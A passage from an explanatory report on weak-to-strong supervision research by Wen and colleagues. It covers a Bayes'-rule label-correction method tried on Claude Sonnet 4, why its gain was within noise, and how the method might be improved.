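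Wen and colleagues also tried the method based on Bayes' rule on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training infrastructure and a dataset of preferences about the helpfulness of chat responses. The best version improved the result by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic's shorter account describes the method in this trial as the agents' most effective one, but the technical report identifies it as the method that scored 0.78, so the trial probably provides no evidence about the one that scored 0.97.

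Wen and colleagues attribute the result to the strong model's prior. When they asked the model to choose between A and B, it favored one over the other by too little to correct many labels. With the error rates in the earlier example, the strong model can overturn the teacher's choice of B only if it gives A a probability above 0.7 / 0.9 ≈ 0.78. If the model is nearly undecided, almost every label stays unchanged, and the method becomes little more than ordinary training on weak labels.

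They suspect that the model had judgement they failed to bring out. They asked it for a single-token answer, A or B. They didn't let it reason before choosing, or compare the probabilities it assigned to the text of each response. Either approach might have produced a more useful prior.
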